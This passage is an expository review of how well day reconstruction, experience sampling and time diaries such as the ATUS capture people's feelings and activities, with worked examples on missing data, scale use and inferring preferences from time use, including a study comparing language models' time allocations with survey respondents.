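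Dockray and colleagues had adjusted these correlations for random error, which makes any two measures agree less than the things they measure. The usual adjustment divides the observed correlation, r, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, r₁ and r₂, where a reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error:

adjusted correlation = r / √(r₁ × r₂)

In Krueger and Schkade's data, for example, net affect and life satisfaction correlated at 0.31, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.59, so the adjusted correlation is 0.31 / √(0.64 × 0.59), or about 0.50. The adjusted figures in the study of working women likewise estimate how well the methods would agree if neither contained random error. A system has to work with the unadjusted ratings, which agree less well.

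*Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments* compared three methods in 90 American adults aged 50 or over. For a week, participants answered up to six prompts a day on their phones and filled in a short diary each evening. They also reconstructed one of those days. The researchers calculated each person's average happiness and sadness, and several measures of how those feelings changed over time. In the table, variability is the standard deviation of a person's own ratings, instability is the typical change from one rating to the next, and inertia is how strongly one rating predicts the next.

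| Correlation with phone reports | Evening diary | Day reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average sadness | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Variability of happiness | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Variability of sadness | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Instability of happiness | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Instability of sadness | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Inertia of happiness | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Inertia of sadness | 0.17 | 0.26 |

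Day reconstruction identified generally happy and generally sad people well. It was much worse at identifying people whose feelings changed a lot, for whom a context-dependent system would seem most useful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to day reconstruction, since it covered one day, with about twelve episodes, while the phone reports and evening diaries covered a week.

For 71 of the participants, the researchers repeated the analysis using phone reports from only the day that the person had reconstructed. This should have removed the handicap of comparing different days, but the correlations hardly changed. If the reconstructions had captured much that was particular to that day, we would expect agreement to rise. But this analysis required only three phone reports per person, and the extra noise from using so few may have cancelled out any improvement.

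Retest results also suggest that a person's usual mood accounts for much of what day reconstruction measures. In Krueger and Schkade's study, the women's net affect on the two Wednesdays correlated at 0.64, about the same as their answers to a single question on life satisfaction (0.59). The U-index was less stable, at 0.50. For individual feelings, the correlations were 0.65 for tiredness, 0.62 for happiness, 0.56 for impatience for an episode to end and 0.54 for stress. None of these figures measures recall alone, because the women were describing two different days.

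Krueger and Schkade then tested whether the women's scores were stable because each woman did similar things on both Wednesdays. They replaced each woman's ratings with the sample's average for each activity, so that scores differed only because of how the women spent their time. Time use accounted for about 1 percent of the stability in net affect. Almost all the rest came from some women feeling better than others whatever they were doing.

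*Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) repeated both kinds of measure over a month and found that general questions about well-being gave more stable answers than day reconstruction. Krueger and Schkade may have found no such advantage because they asked only one question about life satisfaction. A standard scale that averages five questions had a two-week correlation of 0.83 in an earlier study they cite. More stable answers aren't necessarily better for learning about context, though, because a measure that never changed would have perfect retest reliability but couldn't show how a Tuesday evening differs from a Saturday afternoon.

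### What people did, and for how long

Activities, unlike feelings, often leave evidence that others can observe, so researchers can check reports of them against something other than another self-report. For *Testing Self-Report Time-Use Diaries against Objective Instruments in Real Time*, Jonathan Gershuny and colleagues (2020) recruited 148 volunteers in Britain to keep a standard European paper diary for a day. The volunteers also wore a camera that took between 1,500 and 2,000 pictures during their waking hours, and an accelerometer, which records movement, for the full 24 hours. Of the volunteers, 131 returned a usable diary and camera record, and 124 of them also had a usable accelerometer record for the whole day. The diaries agreed well with both devices, for individuals as well as for the group.

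This camera study is the strongest evidence that people can report how they spent a day. It probably overstates the accuracy of everyday diaries a little, since volunteers who know that a camera is recording them have a reason to be careful. They could also fill in the paper diary during the day, whereas an ATUS respondent has to remember everything when the interviewer telephones. Camera recordings also can't show for certain what an activity was for.

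Diaries also seem to be more accurate than people's estimates of their weekly totals. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their weekly working hours with the hours in their ATUS diaries. The estimates were typically 5 to 10 percent higher, and people who claimed to work 75 hours or more overestimated by about 25 hours. This may be because adding up a week from memory is hard and long hours carry some prestige.

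Some of that gap has other causes. People who accidentally guess too high are more likely to end up in the group claiming 75 hours, so that group would look inaccurate even if nobody exaggerated on purpose. The labour force survey also asks about weeks with few public holidays, when people work longer. When the economists Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart compared the same weeks, they found that the survey and the ATUS gave similar averages. So recalled totals may be good enough for a national average but badly wrong for the people who report the longest hours.

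Even for activities, agreement gets worse as the question gets more specific. Lucas and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on the total time people spent in each situation, but poorly on which situation a given person was in at a given moment. This is surprising, because it should be easier to report being in the kitchen than being happy. Small timing errors may explain part of the disagreement. If Maria started dinner at 6:15 but remembers starting at 6:30, her phone report at 6:20 will not match her reconstruction, even if she remembers the rest of the evening well. A preference-learning system that combined her reconstructed feelings with location data from her phone would sometimes attach those feelings to the wrong place.

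### One person's Tuesday

Lucas and colleagues also found quite low agreement about within-person differences in feelings, meaning how one person's feelings vary over a day. An invented example shows how two methods can agree about activities and about people but not about these differences. Maria, Tom and Ruth each cook and then watch television for equal lengths of time on the same Tuesday. They rate their happiness during each activity from 0 to 6 at the time, and again from memory the next day.

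| | Cooking, at the time | Cooking, next day | Television, at the time | Television, next day | Average for the evening (both methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tom | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both methods give cooking an average of 4 and television an average of 2. Both also give the same result for each person, with Maria the least happy and Ruth the happiest. But Maria was happier watching television at the time, and the next day she reports having been happier cooking. All three people's next-day ratings are exactly two points higher for cooking than for television, which could happen if everyone started from their usual mood and adjusted for a shared belief that cooking is more pleasant.

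A statistical office that wants to rank activities could use the next-day ratings without losing anything. But a system that plans Maria's evenings would wrongly learn that she was happier cooking, and might suggest a more elaborate recipe after her next hard shift. Collecting the same kind of data from another ten thousand people would make the averages more precise but wouldn't correct this mistake. If her Tuesday was one of the reversals that define a context-dependent preference, the next-day record no longer shows it.

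Agreement seems to be better for whole days than for moments. Neubauer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Brian Parkinson and others, in which 30 people reported their mood seven times a day for two weeks and rated each day as a whole in the evening. The mean within-person correlation between the day's average and the evening rating was 0.66 for positive feelings and 0.68 for negative ones. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.94, although each was based on at most 14 days and is therefore imprecise. Neubauer and colleagues' own larger samples also showed fairly high agreement. Most people can evidently tell their good days from their bad ones by the evening, so a system that only needed to know what kind of day Maria had could ask her once.

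Recall may also preserve some within-person patterns even when people misremember particular moments. Han, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Mood States and Everyday Creativity*, used both methods for 15 days to ask employees of Chinese companies how they felt and how creative they had been. Among the 23 people with enough data, the average within-person correlation between creativity and feeling active was 0.51 in momentary reports and 0.47 in evening reconstructions. The correlation with creativity did not differ significantly between the methods for any of the ten moods, but with 23 people only a large difference would have been significant. Participants also rated mood and creativity in the same sitting, so someone who believes that she is creative when she feels lively could produce the correlation by either method.

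### Which report is wrong?

Low agreement doesn't prove that the reconstruction is inaccurate. Neubauer and colleagues point out that frequent prompts interrupt people, who may then answer carelessly. Maria might have tapped 1 while draining the pasta because it was the nearest button. People also miss prompts, which leaves gaps in the momentary data. And both of Maria's answers could be right, because a prompt covers one moment and a reconstructed episode may cover an hour. If the prompt arrived just as the pan boiled over, she could accurately rate that moment 1 and the whole episode 3.

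Random error in both reports also limits how well they can agree. Suppose that half of the variation in each method's ratings within a person's day is random, so that each has a reliability of 0.5. By the adjustment formula, even if both methods measured the same feeling, the expected correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then be much weaker evidence against recall than it seems. Researchers could estimate the error in momentary reports by asking about the same feeling in two slightly different ways at each prompt, but few comparisons of the methods have done this.

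There are signs that reconstructed ratings depend more on people's expectations than momentary ratings do. This is more specific evidence against day reconstruction than weak agreement between the two methods, because careless tapping would weaken agreement but wouldn't by itself pull next-day ratings towards what people expect to feel. Lucas and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it needs a direct test. For example, researchers could ask people in advance how pleasant they expect each activity to be, then see whether those forecasts predict the next-day ratings after accounting for what people reported at the time.

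Averaging repeated reports reduces independent errors but not a bias that the reports share. If a single report has a reliability of r, the average of k similar reports has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent. With r at 0.5, the average of four evenings has a reliability of 0.8. So a system could still learn how Maria usually feels when she cooks after a long shift, even if some of her taps are careless. But if she reconstructs each evening from her belief that she enjoys cooking, every report will contain the same mistake, and the system will become more confident in a wrong answer. A few prompts while she is cooking would help to reveal the mistake.

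## Who answers, at which moments, and does being asked change the answer?

A few prompts while Maria is cooking can correct her memory only if she has joined the study, notices the phone and thinks about her answer. Many people never join. Those who do miss some prompts, and weeks of questions may change what they report. Collecting more data the same way doesn't fix this, because the extra reports come from the same kinds of people at the same kinds of moments.

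### Who takes part

The share of selected people who gave an American Time Use Survey (ATUS) interview fell from 65.4 percent in November 2002, during rehearsals for the survey, to 56.7 percent in May 2003, according to *Response Rates Analysis*. It was 40.1 percent in 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for ATUS Well-being Module*) and averaged 35.7 percent from 2021 to 2023 (the Bureau's *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*). It has probably fallen further. The Bureau's *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* gives about 7,700 interviews for 2024, a rate of about 32 percent if the number of eligible people stayed the same. Nearly all the people interviewed in 2013 also answered the questions about feelings, with 94 percent completing the well-being module.

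When the Bureau asked people in 2004 why they had refused the ATUS, the main reason was that they were tired of the monthly labour force survey, from which the ATUS draws its sample. That survey also has nonresponse, and now yields interviews with about 42,500 of roughly 60,000 eligible households each month.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who refuse spend their days much like the people who answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household and establishment survey response rates* warns that response rates are a poor guide to bias, and raising the rate can make the data worse. In a field test, letting people switch to another day of the week raised response by about four percentage points, but simulations by Jay Stewart showed that this would exaggerate time away from home. Suppose an interviewer calls on Tuesday to ask about Monday, but the person is out. If the interviewer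 calls again on Wednesday and asks about Tuesday, the diary will cover a day when the person was out. The ATUS interviewer instead waits until the following Tuesday and asks about the day before.

Evidence is mixed on whether the survey misses busy people, as researchers have long suspected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that Abraham and colleagues found little support for this suspicion, but a later Census Bureau study found that people with longer working hours were harder to reach. Researchers have also long suspected that the survey misses people with few social ties. Abraham and colleagues did find that people with weak ties to their communities responded less, mostly because interviewers could not reach them. Most of the analyses found that nonresponse had only small effects on average hours.

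Volunteering is the clearest exception. The *Summary of ATUS Nonresponse Bias Studies* describes how Abraham, Helms and Presser (2009) compared ATUS respondents and non-respondents using both groups' answers to an earlier survey about volunteering. Respondents were more likely to volunteer and spent more time on it, even within the same demographic groups, so the ATUS overestimates volunteer hours. The Bureau's weights can't correct this, because they match the sample to the population on characteristics such as age, sex, race and education, and not on willingness to give unpaid time, which both volunteering and the 18-minute interview require. Comparisons between groups were more reliable, since the ATUS and the earlier survey showed similar patterns in which kinds of people volunteer more.

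Experience sampling takes much more effort from participants, and most studies don't report how many people decline. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites a meta-analysis, mainly of studies of adults, in which 53 percent of the people asked agreed to take part. Only 12 of its 43 studies reported this participation rate. If 53 percent join and then answer about four-fifths of their prompts, the reports cover only about 42 percent of the moments the researchers meant to sample. Arthur Stone and colleagues concluded in *A Population-Based Investigation of Participation Rate and Self-Selection Bias* that self-selection may bias both one-off surveys and momentary studies, by an amount that depends on the research question.

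### One day per person, and 43 days without diaries

Each ATUS respondent describes a single day. The survey assigns 10 percent of its sample to each weekday and 25 percent to each weekend day. If Maria sings only at her Tuesday choir practice, there is a 90 percent chance that her diary would show no singing.

This doesn't distort national averages, but it hides how activities are distributed across people. If one person in seven sings on a given day, the diaries can't show whether everyone sings once a week or a seventh of the population sings daily. A system that suggests activities should treat these two populations very differently.

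The survey also interviews only one person per household. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered measuring how household members divide their time, but decided that this would be too expensive and the data would be too poor. Maria's diary can show that she cooked dinner, but not whether her husband was at work or had offered to cook.

The 2025 government shutdown left a further gap. Interviewing stopped from 1 October to 12 November, and because each interview covers the day before, there are no diaries for 30 September to 11 November. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, the usual eight-week calling period was not extended. People due for an interview during the shutdown therefore had fewer chances to respond, and their response rate was low even though interviewers worked extra hours afterwards.

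The Bureau kept its usual weighting method, so diaries from the 49 days between 12 November and 30 December, which include Thanksgiving and Christmas, represent all 92 days of the fourth quarter. Americans' time use has historically varied little by season, which suggests that the annual averages are not far off, but the Bureau says it cannot quantify the effect. Developers who want to model what people do in October need data from other years. The data also can't show how people affected by the shutdown spent the missing weeks, which might have shown what they do when their routine suddenly changes.

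### Which moments people miss

People who join experience-sampling studies answer most of their prompts. *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of studies of exercise, diet, drinking, smoking and sexual health, found an average response rate of 81.4 percent across 348 studies. The rate can be much lower in individual studies. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in Ireland, Germany, France and the Czech Republic received more than eleven short surveys a day for nine days and answered 63.4 percent of them. They answered less often at weekends than on weekdays and less often in the afternoon and evening than in the morning, and these periods include much of people's free time.

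Whether missed prompts matter depends on why people miss them. If an app sometimes crashes at random, the data are "missing completely at random", and researchers lose precision but the averages stay unbiased. If people miss prompts for reasons the researchers have recorded, such as age or location, the data are "missing at random" and standard methods can correct for the gaps. Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of an answer depends on the missing answer itself or on something else the researchers didn't record. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, give the example of someone who ignores a question about mood while waiting for the dentist.

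These cases are hard to tell apart because someone who misses a prompt doesn't report what she was doing. For *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) therefore asked 228 university students to wear an audio recorder for a week while answering up to four prompts a day. They coded 46 variables from the recordings and used them to predict which reports the students missed. Across 3,678 observations, they found very little evidence that missed reports were related to the things such studies usually investigate. This is reassuring for studies of relatively healthy students, but it may not hold for people who are ill or work irregular shifts. A recorder also can't pick up a low mood that someone keeps to herself.

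Reiter and Schoedel instead used phone sensors to study 592 adults in Germany, who answered 78.2 percent of 26,750 prompts. They gave a statistical model up to 402 measures of each person, situation and recent behaviour. Given one answered and one missed prompt, the model correctly identified the answered one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of this improvement came from data on how reliably the person had answered before, without which the figure fell to 59 percent. People answered somewhat more often at home or at work, and less often on trains or in noisy places.

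These figures may understate the bias in that study, because the app showed a prompt only when the participant next used the phone. If that didn't happen within the scheduled period, the app dropped the prompt and the researchers did not count it as missed. They reasonably wanted to avoid making people pick up their phones, but a swim or a long dinner with the phone in a coat pocket could go unrecorded without lowering the response rate.

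In some studies, missed prompts are clearly related to the subject of the research. Reinhardt, Mayen and Wilhelm (2024), in *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, studied how digital media affect the well-being and schoolwork of 347 adolescents, and found that those with poorer grades missed more prompts. The study therefore had less information about these pupils, who were especially important to its question about schoolwork.

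Software that tries not to interrupt people can create similar gaps. *A Methodology and System For Big-Thick Data Collection* (Kayongo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler trained to predict when students were studying so that it could avoid interrupting them. Its best version was right 75.1 percent of the time. The better such a scheduler works, the fewer reports it collects about how students feel while studying. A system trained on those reports would have the least data on an activity that takes up much of a student's day. Sending a few prompts at random times, whatever the scheduler predicts, would help fill the gap.

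### Correcting for missed prompts

Suppose Tom spends half his time with other people, with a happiness of 5, and half alone, with a happiness of 3. His true average happiness is 4. He answers 40 percent of prompts when he is with other people and 80 percent when he is alone.

| | In company | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 50 | 50 |
| Prompts answered | 20 | 40 |
| Happiness in each answer | 5 | 3 |
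| Weight for each answer | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 |
| Answers after weighting | 50 | 50 |

The average of his 60 answers is (20 × 5 + 40 × 3) / 60, or 3.67. The answers also overstate his time alone, because only a third of them come from time in company. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its response probability makes the two situations count equally and brings the average back to 4.

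This works only if Tom's chance of answering depends on company and nothing else related to his happiness. Suppose instead that his happiness in company is 6 half the time and 4 the other half, and that he answers 20 percent of prompts in the happier moments and 60 percent in the others. He still answers 20 of the 50 prompts in company, but five answers are 6 and fifteen are 4, so their average is 4.5. The weighted average for all his time is then 3.75 instead of 4, and a researcher could not detect the mistake from his answers or response rates.

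For preference learning, the difference between the two situations may matter more than the overall average. In the first version of the example, Tom's answers correctly show that he is two points happier in company, even before weighting. In the second version, the difference shrinks to 1.5, and weighting doesn't help.

Weighting also requires knowing whether Tom was with other people when he missed a prompt. His phone might detect other people's devices nearby, or he could report it in the next questionnaire. If he never answers while driving, for example, there are no answers from that situation to weight. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, therefore treat the idea that prompts capture a representative set of moments as an assumption that needs testing.

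### Does repeated asking change people?

Someone who has to rate her happiness six times a day may start paying more attention to it or avoiding whatever she keeps rating badly. Psychologists call such effects reactivity, and studies of them have had mixed results. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 151 students to complete a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. As the study went on, the students completed the questionnaires faster and their ratings varied less from one moment to the next.

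The faster answers could come from practice. The narrower range of ratings is more worrying for anyone studying context, because researchers learn how situations affect a person from the variation in her ratings. Her feelings may have become steadier, or she may have started tapping the same number out of habit.

Careless answers make situations look more alike than they are. Suppose Tom's real ratings differ by two points between being in company and being alone, but a fifth of his answers are careless taps that average the same in both. The measured difference would be 1.6 points. Researchers can screen out some careless answers by looking for impossibly fast responses or identical ratings on every item, but someone who feels the same all afternoon may also give identical ratings.

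Long questionnaires seem to harm the data more than frequent ones do. In an experiment with 163 students, longer questionnaires increased the burden and reduced the number and quality of answers, while more frequent prompts did not. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), which compared 488 studies, found lower response rates in studies with more prompts and more days. But those studies may also have differed in other ways, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of frequency. Asking a few questions often therefore seems better than asking many questions occasionally.

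People tire of long studies. *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) followed 196 students who drank alcohol and found that their response rate fell from 88.9 to 70 percent. Surprise bonuses did not help, and students completed fewer surveys in the week after they won a gift card. The researchers found no differences in personality, mental health or substance use between students who answered more and those who answered less. That makes serious bias less likely, but the decline would last much longer for a system that learns from someone for years.

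### First answers and flattering answers

People also tend to report stronger negative feelings the first time they answer than they do later. Their mood might have improved, or they might have become bored with the questions. Patrick Shrout and colleagues (2017) tested these explanations by randomly assigning participants to different starting dates. New and experienced participants should therefore have felt much the same on any given date, yet those answering for the first time reported more negative feelings. Shrout and colleagues concluded that the first reports are too high, rather than the later ones too low.

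In experience sampling, researchers can discard the first day or two of answers. They can't do this with the ATUS module or a one-time day reconstruction, because every respondent is answering for the first time. If the same bias applies there, those surveys overstate negative feelings. Comparisons between activities would still be sound if the bias were equal for all of them, but stress levels in such a survey wouldn't be comparable with those from the third week of a phone study.

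Some people may give answers that make them look good. In *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research*, Pejovic, Lathia and colleagues (2015) say a major drawback of the traditional method is that it relies on honest self-reports. They suggest that people feel less embarrassed answering a questionnaire on their own phone, and that sensors can check facts such as location. Sensors are much less able to check feelings, such as whether a father enjoyed bathing his children. Wanting to sound like a good parent may be another reason people reported more happiness during childcare in the Princeton telephone interviews than on the Texas forms.

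ATUS interviewers avoid the problem on some subjects by not asking. The survey counts private activities as personal care, and interviewers generally skip the questions about where they happened and who was present because, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the answers can be sensitive. The survey therefore provides little information about intimate relations, which ranked highest for net affect in the Texas study.

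### When two people both answer 4

Even honest and careful people may use a scale differently. Ruth might give a 6 whenever she is having a good time, while Tom saves 6 for his wedding day. A simple model of this is

r = a + b × f

where f is the strength of the feeling, r is the rating, a is how high or low a person's ratings tend to be, and b is how much of the scale she uses. Suppose Ruth's ratings equal her feelings, so a is 0 and b is 1, while for Tom a is 1 and b is 0.5. When both answer 4, Ruth's feeling has a strength of 4 and Tom's has a strength of 6.

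Researchers often deal with this by within-person centring, which means subtracting each person's average from that person's ratings. Suppose Ruth and Tom each spend half their time with friends and half doing laundry, and both have feelings of strength 6 when with friends and strength 2 when doing laundry.

| | With friends | Laundry | Average | With friends, centred | Laundry, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
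| Ruth's ratings | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Tom's ratings | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |

Centring removes a but leaves b, so Tom still appears to care half as much as Ruth about whether he sees friends or does laundry, though they feel the same. A system dividing one free evening between them would wrongly favour Ruth. It would still rank Tom's own activities correctly, because his ratings rise whenever his feelings do. Scale differences therefore matter more for weighing different people's wishes than for learning one person's ranking.

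Dividing each centred rating by the person's standard deviation would make Ruth and Tom look identical. That is correct in this example, but it would be wrong for two people who used the scale in the same way and differed in how strongly situations affected them. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is true. Centring similarly removes real differences in happiness along with differences in scale use, so someone who is miserable all week looks the same as someone who is content all week.

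Centring also needs enough ratings to estimate the person's average well. In the ATUS module, people rate at most three activities. If the computer happens to pick three enjoyable ones and a respondent rates each of them 6, centring turns all three ratings into 0, as if the activities were no more enjoyable than usual for her.

The U-index would give Ruth and Tom the same score for the same day if each used the rating scale the same way for good and bad feelings, but it ignores how strong those feelings are. The exaggerated negative feelings in first reports would raise the index, since they can push a negative rating above a positive one. The index also can't correct for missed prompts, so if Tom ignores his phone whenever he is miserable, his score will be too low however he uses the scale.

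### People who never appear

The ATUS covers civilians aged 15 or over who live in households, so it omits children, soldiers and people in prisons or nursing homes. Its interviewers don't accept answers on someone else's behalf. Experience sampling studies do include older children and teenagers, and *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) reviews how often young people take part, answer prompts and stay in these studies. But a three-year-old can't rate her happiness from 0 to 6, and a parent's rating of it may reflect the parent's own feelings.

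Although the ATUS is a national survey, it has difficulty including people without a telephone. It sends money to people in households with no known phone number and relies on them to call the interviewers. These people are more likely than others to be Black or Hispanic, and they tend to have less education and lower incomes. In the field test, visiting people at home raised response, especially in households without a phone number, but the Bureau judged it too expensive. Phone-based experience sampling can be even more selective. Reiter and Schoedel's participants had to be aged 18 to 65, speak fluent German and own an Android phone that nobody else used.

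Coverage also varies by country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, citing a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, says at least 32 countries besides the United States collect time-use data. Some poorer countries have run diary surveys, but most low-income countries have no regular series, and even less data on how people feel during their activities. Weighting can't fill these gaps, because it only makes existing answers count for more. A model trained on reports of American and European evenings may be badly wrong about what people want in a home without reliable electricity, and developers would need reports from such homes to check.

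## Can preferences be inferred from how people divide their time?

Time is easier to compare across people than ratings are, because 45 minutes of cooking is the same length in anyone's diary, while one person's 4 for happiness may mean something different from another's. If people mostly spend their time on what they want, a system could learn their preferences from time diaries alone. Economists call this approach revealed preference. They assume that a person chose the best option available and work out what she must value for that to be true.

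In 1965 the economist Gary Becker described the household as being like a small firm, which combines time with bought goods to produce what its members want. As Krueger and colleagues explain, cooking matters in Becker's model only because of the meal. Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter (1975) extended the model so that cooking itself could be pleasant or unpleasant. The extended model is more realistic, but it makes choices harder to interpret, because someone who cooks for an hour may enjoy cooking or may just want to eat.

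Revealed preference also assumes that people spend their time well, which Krueger and colleagues don't assume when they sum feelings over a day. If Maria regrets half the television she watches, revealed preference still counts every minute as wanted.

### The simplest model

Suppose a person has T = 1,440 minutes a day and spends h₁ minutes on the first activity, h₂ on the second, and so on. The value of the day to her is

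U = w₁ ln h₁ + w₂ ln h₂ + w₃ ln h₃ + …

The weights w stand for her tastes. The logarithm makes each extra minute worth less than the one before, so going from 100 to 200 minutes adds only as much value as going from 10 to 20.

In the best possible day, one more minute must be worth the same in every activity. Otherwise she could improve the day by moving a minute from one activity to another. The value of one more minute of activity j is the derivative wⱼ / hⱼ. If μ is the common value, then wⱼ / hⱼ = μ, so hⱼ = wⱼ / μ. The minutes have to add up to T, which means that μ = (w₁ + w₂ + …) / T. Therefore

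hⱼ / T = wⱼ / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In this model, each activity's share of the day equals its share of the total weight, so dividing the time spent on it by the length of the day gives its relative weight. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model to compare language models with ATUS respondents. The table applies the simple version to the average day in the paper's sample.

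| Activity | Minutes a day | Implied weight | Implied weight if 420 minutes of sleep and personal care are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 247 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Leisure | 266 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Sleep and personal care | 578 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Other | 349 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The weights can't show which activity people would like more of, because by construction the next minute of sleep is worth exactly as much as the next minute of leisure. Sleep's weight of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that people value sleep most. Much of sleep is also a biological need. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, count eating, sleeping and personal care as leisure only beyond a combined seven hours a day. The last column makes a similar adjustment, replacing ln h with ln(h − 420) for sleep and personal care. Sleep then falls from first place to last,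 even though the time-use data are the same.

The logarithm also implies that anyone with any taste for work does some every day, because ln 0 is minus infinity, but at least a quarter of the diaries in the sample contain no work. Most of these are presumably days off. Applied to single days, the model would give Maria a strong taste for work on Tuesday and none on Saturday. The average of 247 minutes a day also looks doubtful, because it comes to only 29 hours a week in a sample where everyone has earnings. Half of all ATUS diaries cover weekends, and the average probably gives them too much weight.

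### Identical tastes, different contracts

Anna and Ben are hypothetical people with the same preferences. Their weights are 1/6 for work, 1/4 for leisure, 1/3 for sleep and personal care, and 1/4 for everything else, so both would choose to work four hours a day. Ben's contract is for four hours, but Anna's employer requires eight, and she can't afford to refuse. Each divides the remaining time in the way that best fits their preferences.

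| | Work | Leisure | Sleep and personal care | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's minutes | 240 | 360 | 480 | 360 |
| Ben's inferred weights | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Anna's minutes | 480 | 288 | 384 | 288 |
| Anna's inferred weights | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

According to the model, Anna likes work twice as much as Ben does. A system that relied on this might offer her overtime when she would rather work fewer hours. Her diary doesn't reveal the mistake, but the day reconstruction form would, because it includes a question about whether she would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

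Even under the contract, both of them spend four minutes on sleep and personal care for every three on leisure, which is the true ratio of the weights on those activities. People's choices among the activities they control can therefore be informative about their preferences even when their working hours are not.

### Inverse optimisation and XChoice

Inferring the goals behind a schedule is called inverse optimisation. An ordinary optimisation problem starts with an objective and finds the best decision. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the inverse problem as taking decisions as input and producing an objective or a set of constraints as output. The division by 1,440 above is a very easy case. *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours* (Hasada and Honma, 2026) describes a harder one from 2012, in which Joseph Chow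 and Will Recker used households' daily schedules to estimate both how the households weighed their objectives and when they wanted to arrive.

Qi and colleagues let the weights depend on a person's age, sex, education, weekly earnings, race and whether they live with a partner. They chose the coefficients whose predicted shares of the day best matched those of 4,307 ATUS respondents. Then they gave five language models descriptions of the same people, asked the models to divide up the day's 1,440 minutes, and fitted the same equations to the answers. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, all of which have since been surpassed by newer models.

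The researchers compared the two sets of coefficients using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the coefficients have the same pattern, whatever their size, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Claude was closest to people, with a similarity of 0.78 for work, while Qwen had negative similarities for all three activities. Average differences in the size of the coefficients gave a similar ranking, from 0.094 for Claude to 0.189 for Qwen.

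But these scores depend heavily on very few people. The sample includes about 34 Native American and 8 Pacific Islander respondents, and Qi and colleagues consider the estimates for these groups too unstable to discuss in their main results. Both groups still count towards the similarity scores. The table shows the similarities calculated from the published coefficients, with and without these two groups.

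| | Leisure: all | Leisure: without | Sleep and care: all | Sleep and care: without | Work: all | Work: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 | 0.62 | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | −0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.02 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.54 |

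Removing 1 percent of the sample makes every negative similarity positive and moves Qwen from last place to first for leisure. Claude still leads for work and sleep.

Among the larger groups, the language models' results differed most from the human data for Black and married respondents. In the human data, Black respondents spent more time on work, leisure and sleep relative to "other" than white respondents did. The leisure coefficient was 0.164 for people but clearly lower for all five language models, ranging from −0.022 for Llama to −0.119 for DeepSeek. Married people spent less time on all three relative to "other", while in GPT-4o's responses they spent slightly more on work and sleep. "Other" probably includes most housework and child care, and the equations have no variable for children, so a married woman who is up at night with a baby would appear to have a weaker preference for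 sleep.

The language models also had a different task from the survey respondents. Their instruction was to maximise happiness on a typical day, whereas respondents reported what they had done on one particular day, whatever their reasons for doing it. The printed prompt doesn't mention partners. If the researchers used it unchanged, the language models had no information about who was married, although GPT-4o's answers for married and single people differ enough to suggest that it had this information.

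In a follow-up test, the researchers gave two language models excerpts from research on time use. GPT-4o's similarity score for married people rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. Some of the excerpts were poor matches, such as findings about urban African American teenagers that the software retrieved for a 53-year-old Black man with an advanced degree. The starting scores are also puzzling, since GPT-4o's score for Black respondents is −0.83 in this test but the main coefficients give about 0.4.

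Qi and colleagues argue that their coefficients capture stable preferences because they changed less than those of an ordinary regression when the mix of people in the sample changed slightly. This stability is useful, but it can't separate tastes from constraints. Anna's contract, for example, would still constrain her time if the sample contained a few more married people.

### A formula that doesn't match its coefficients

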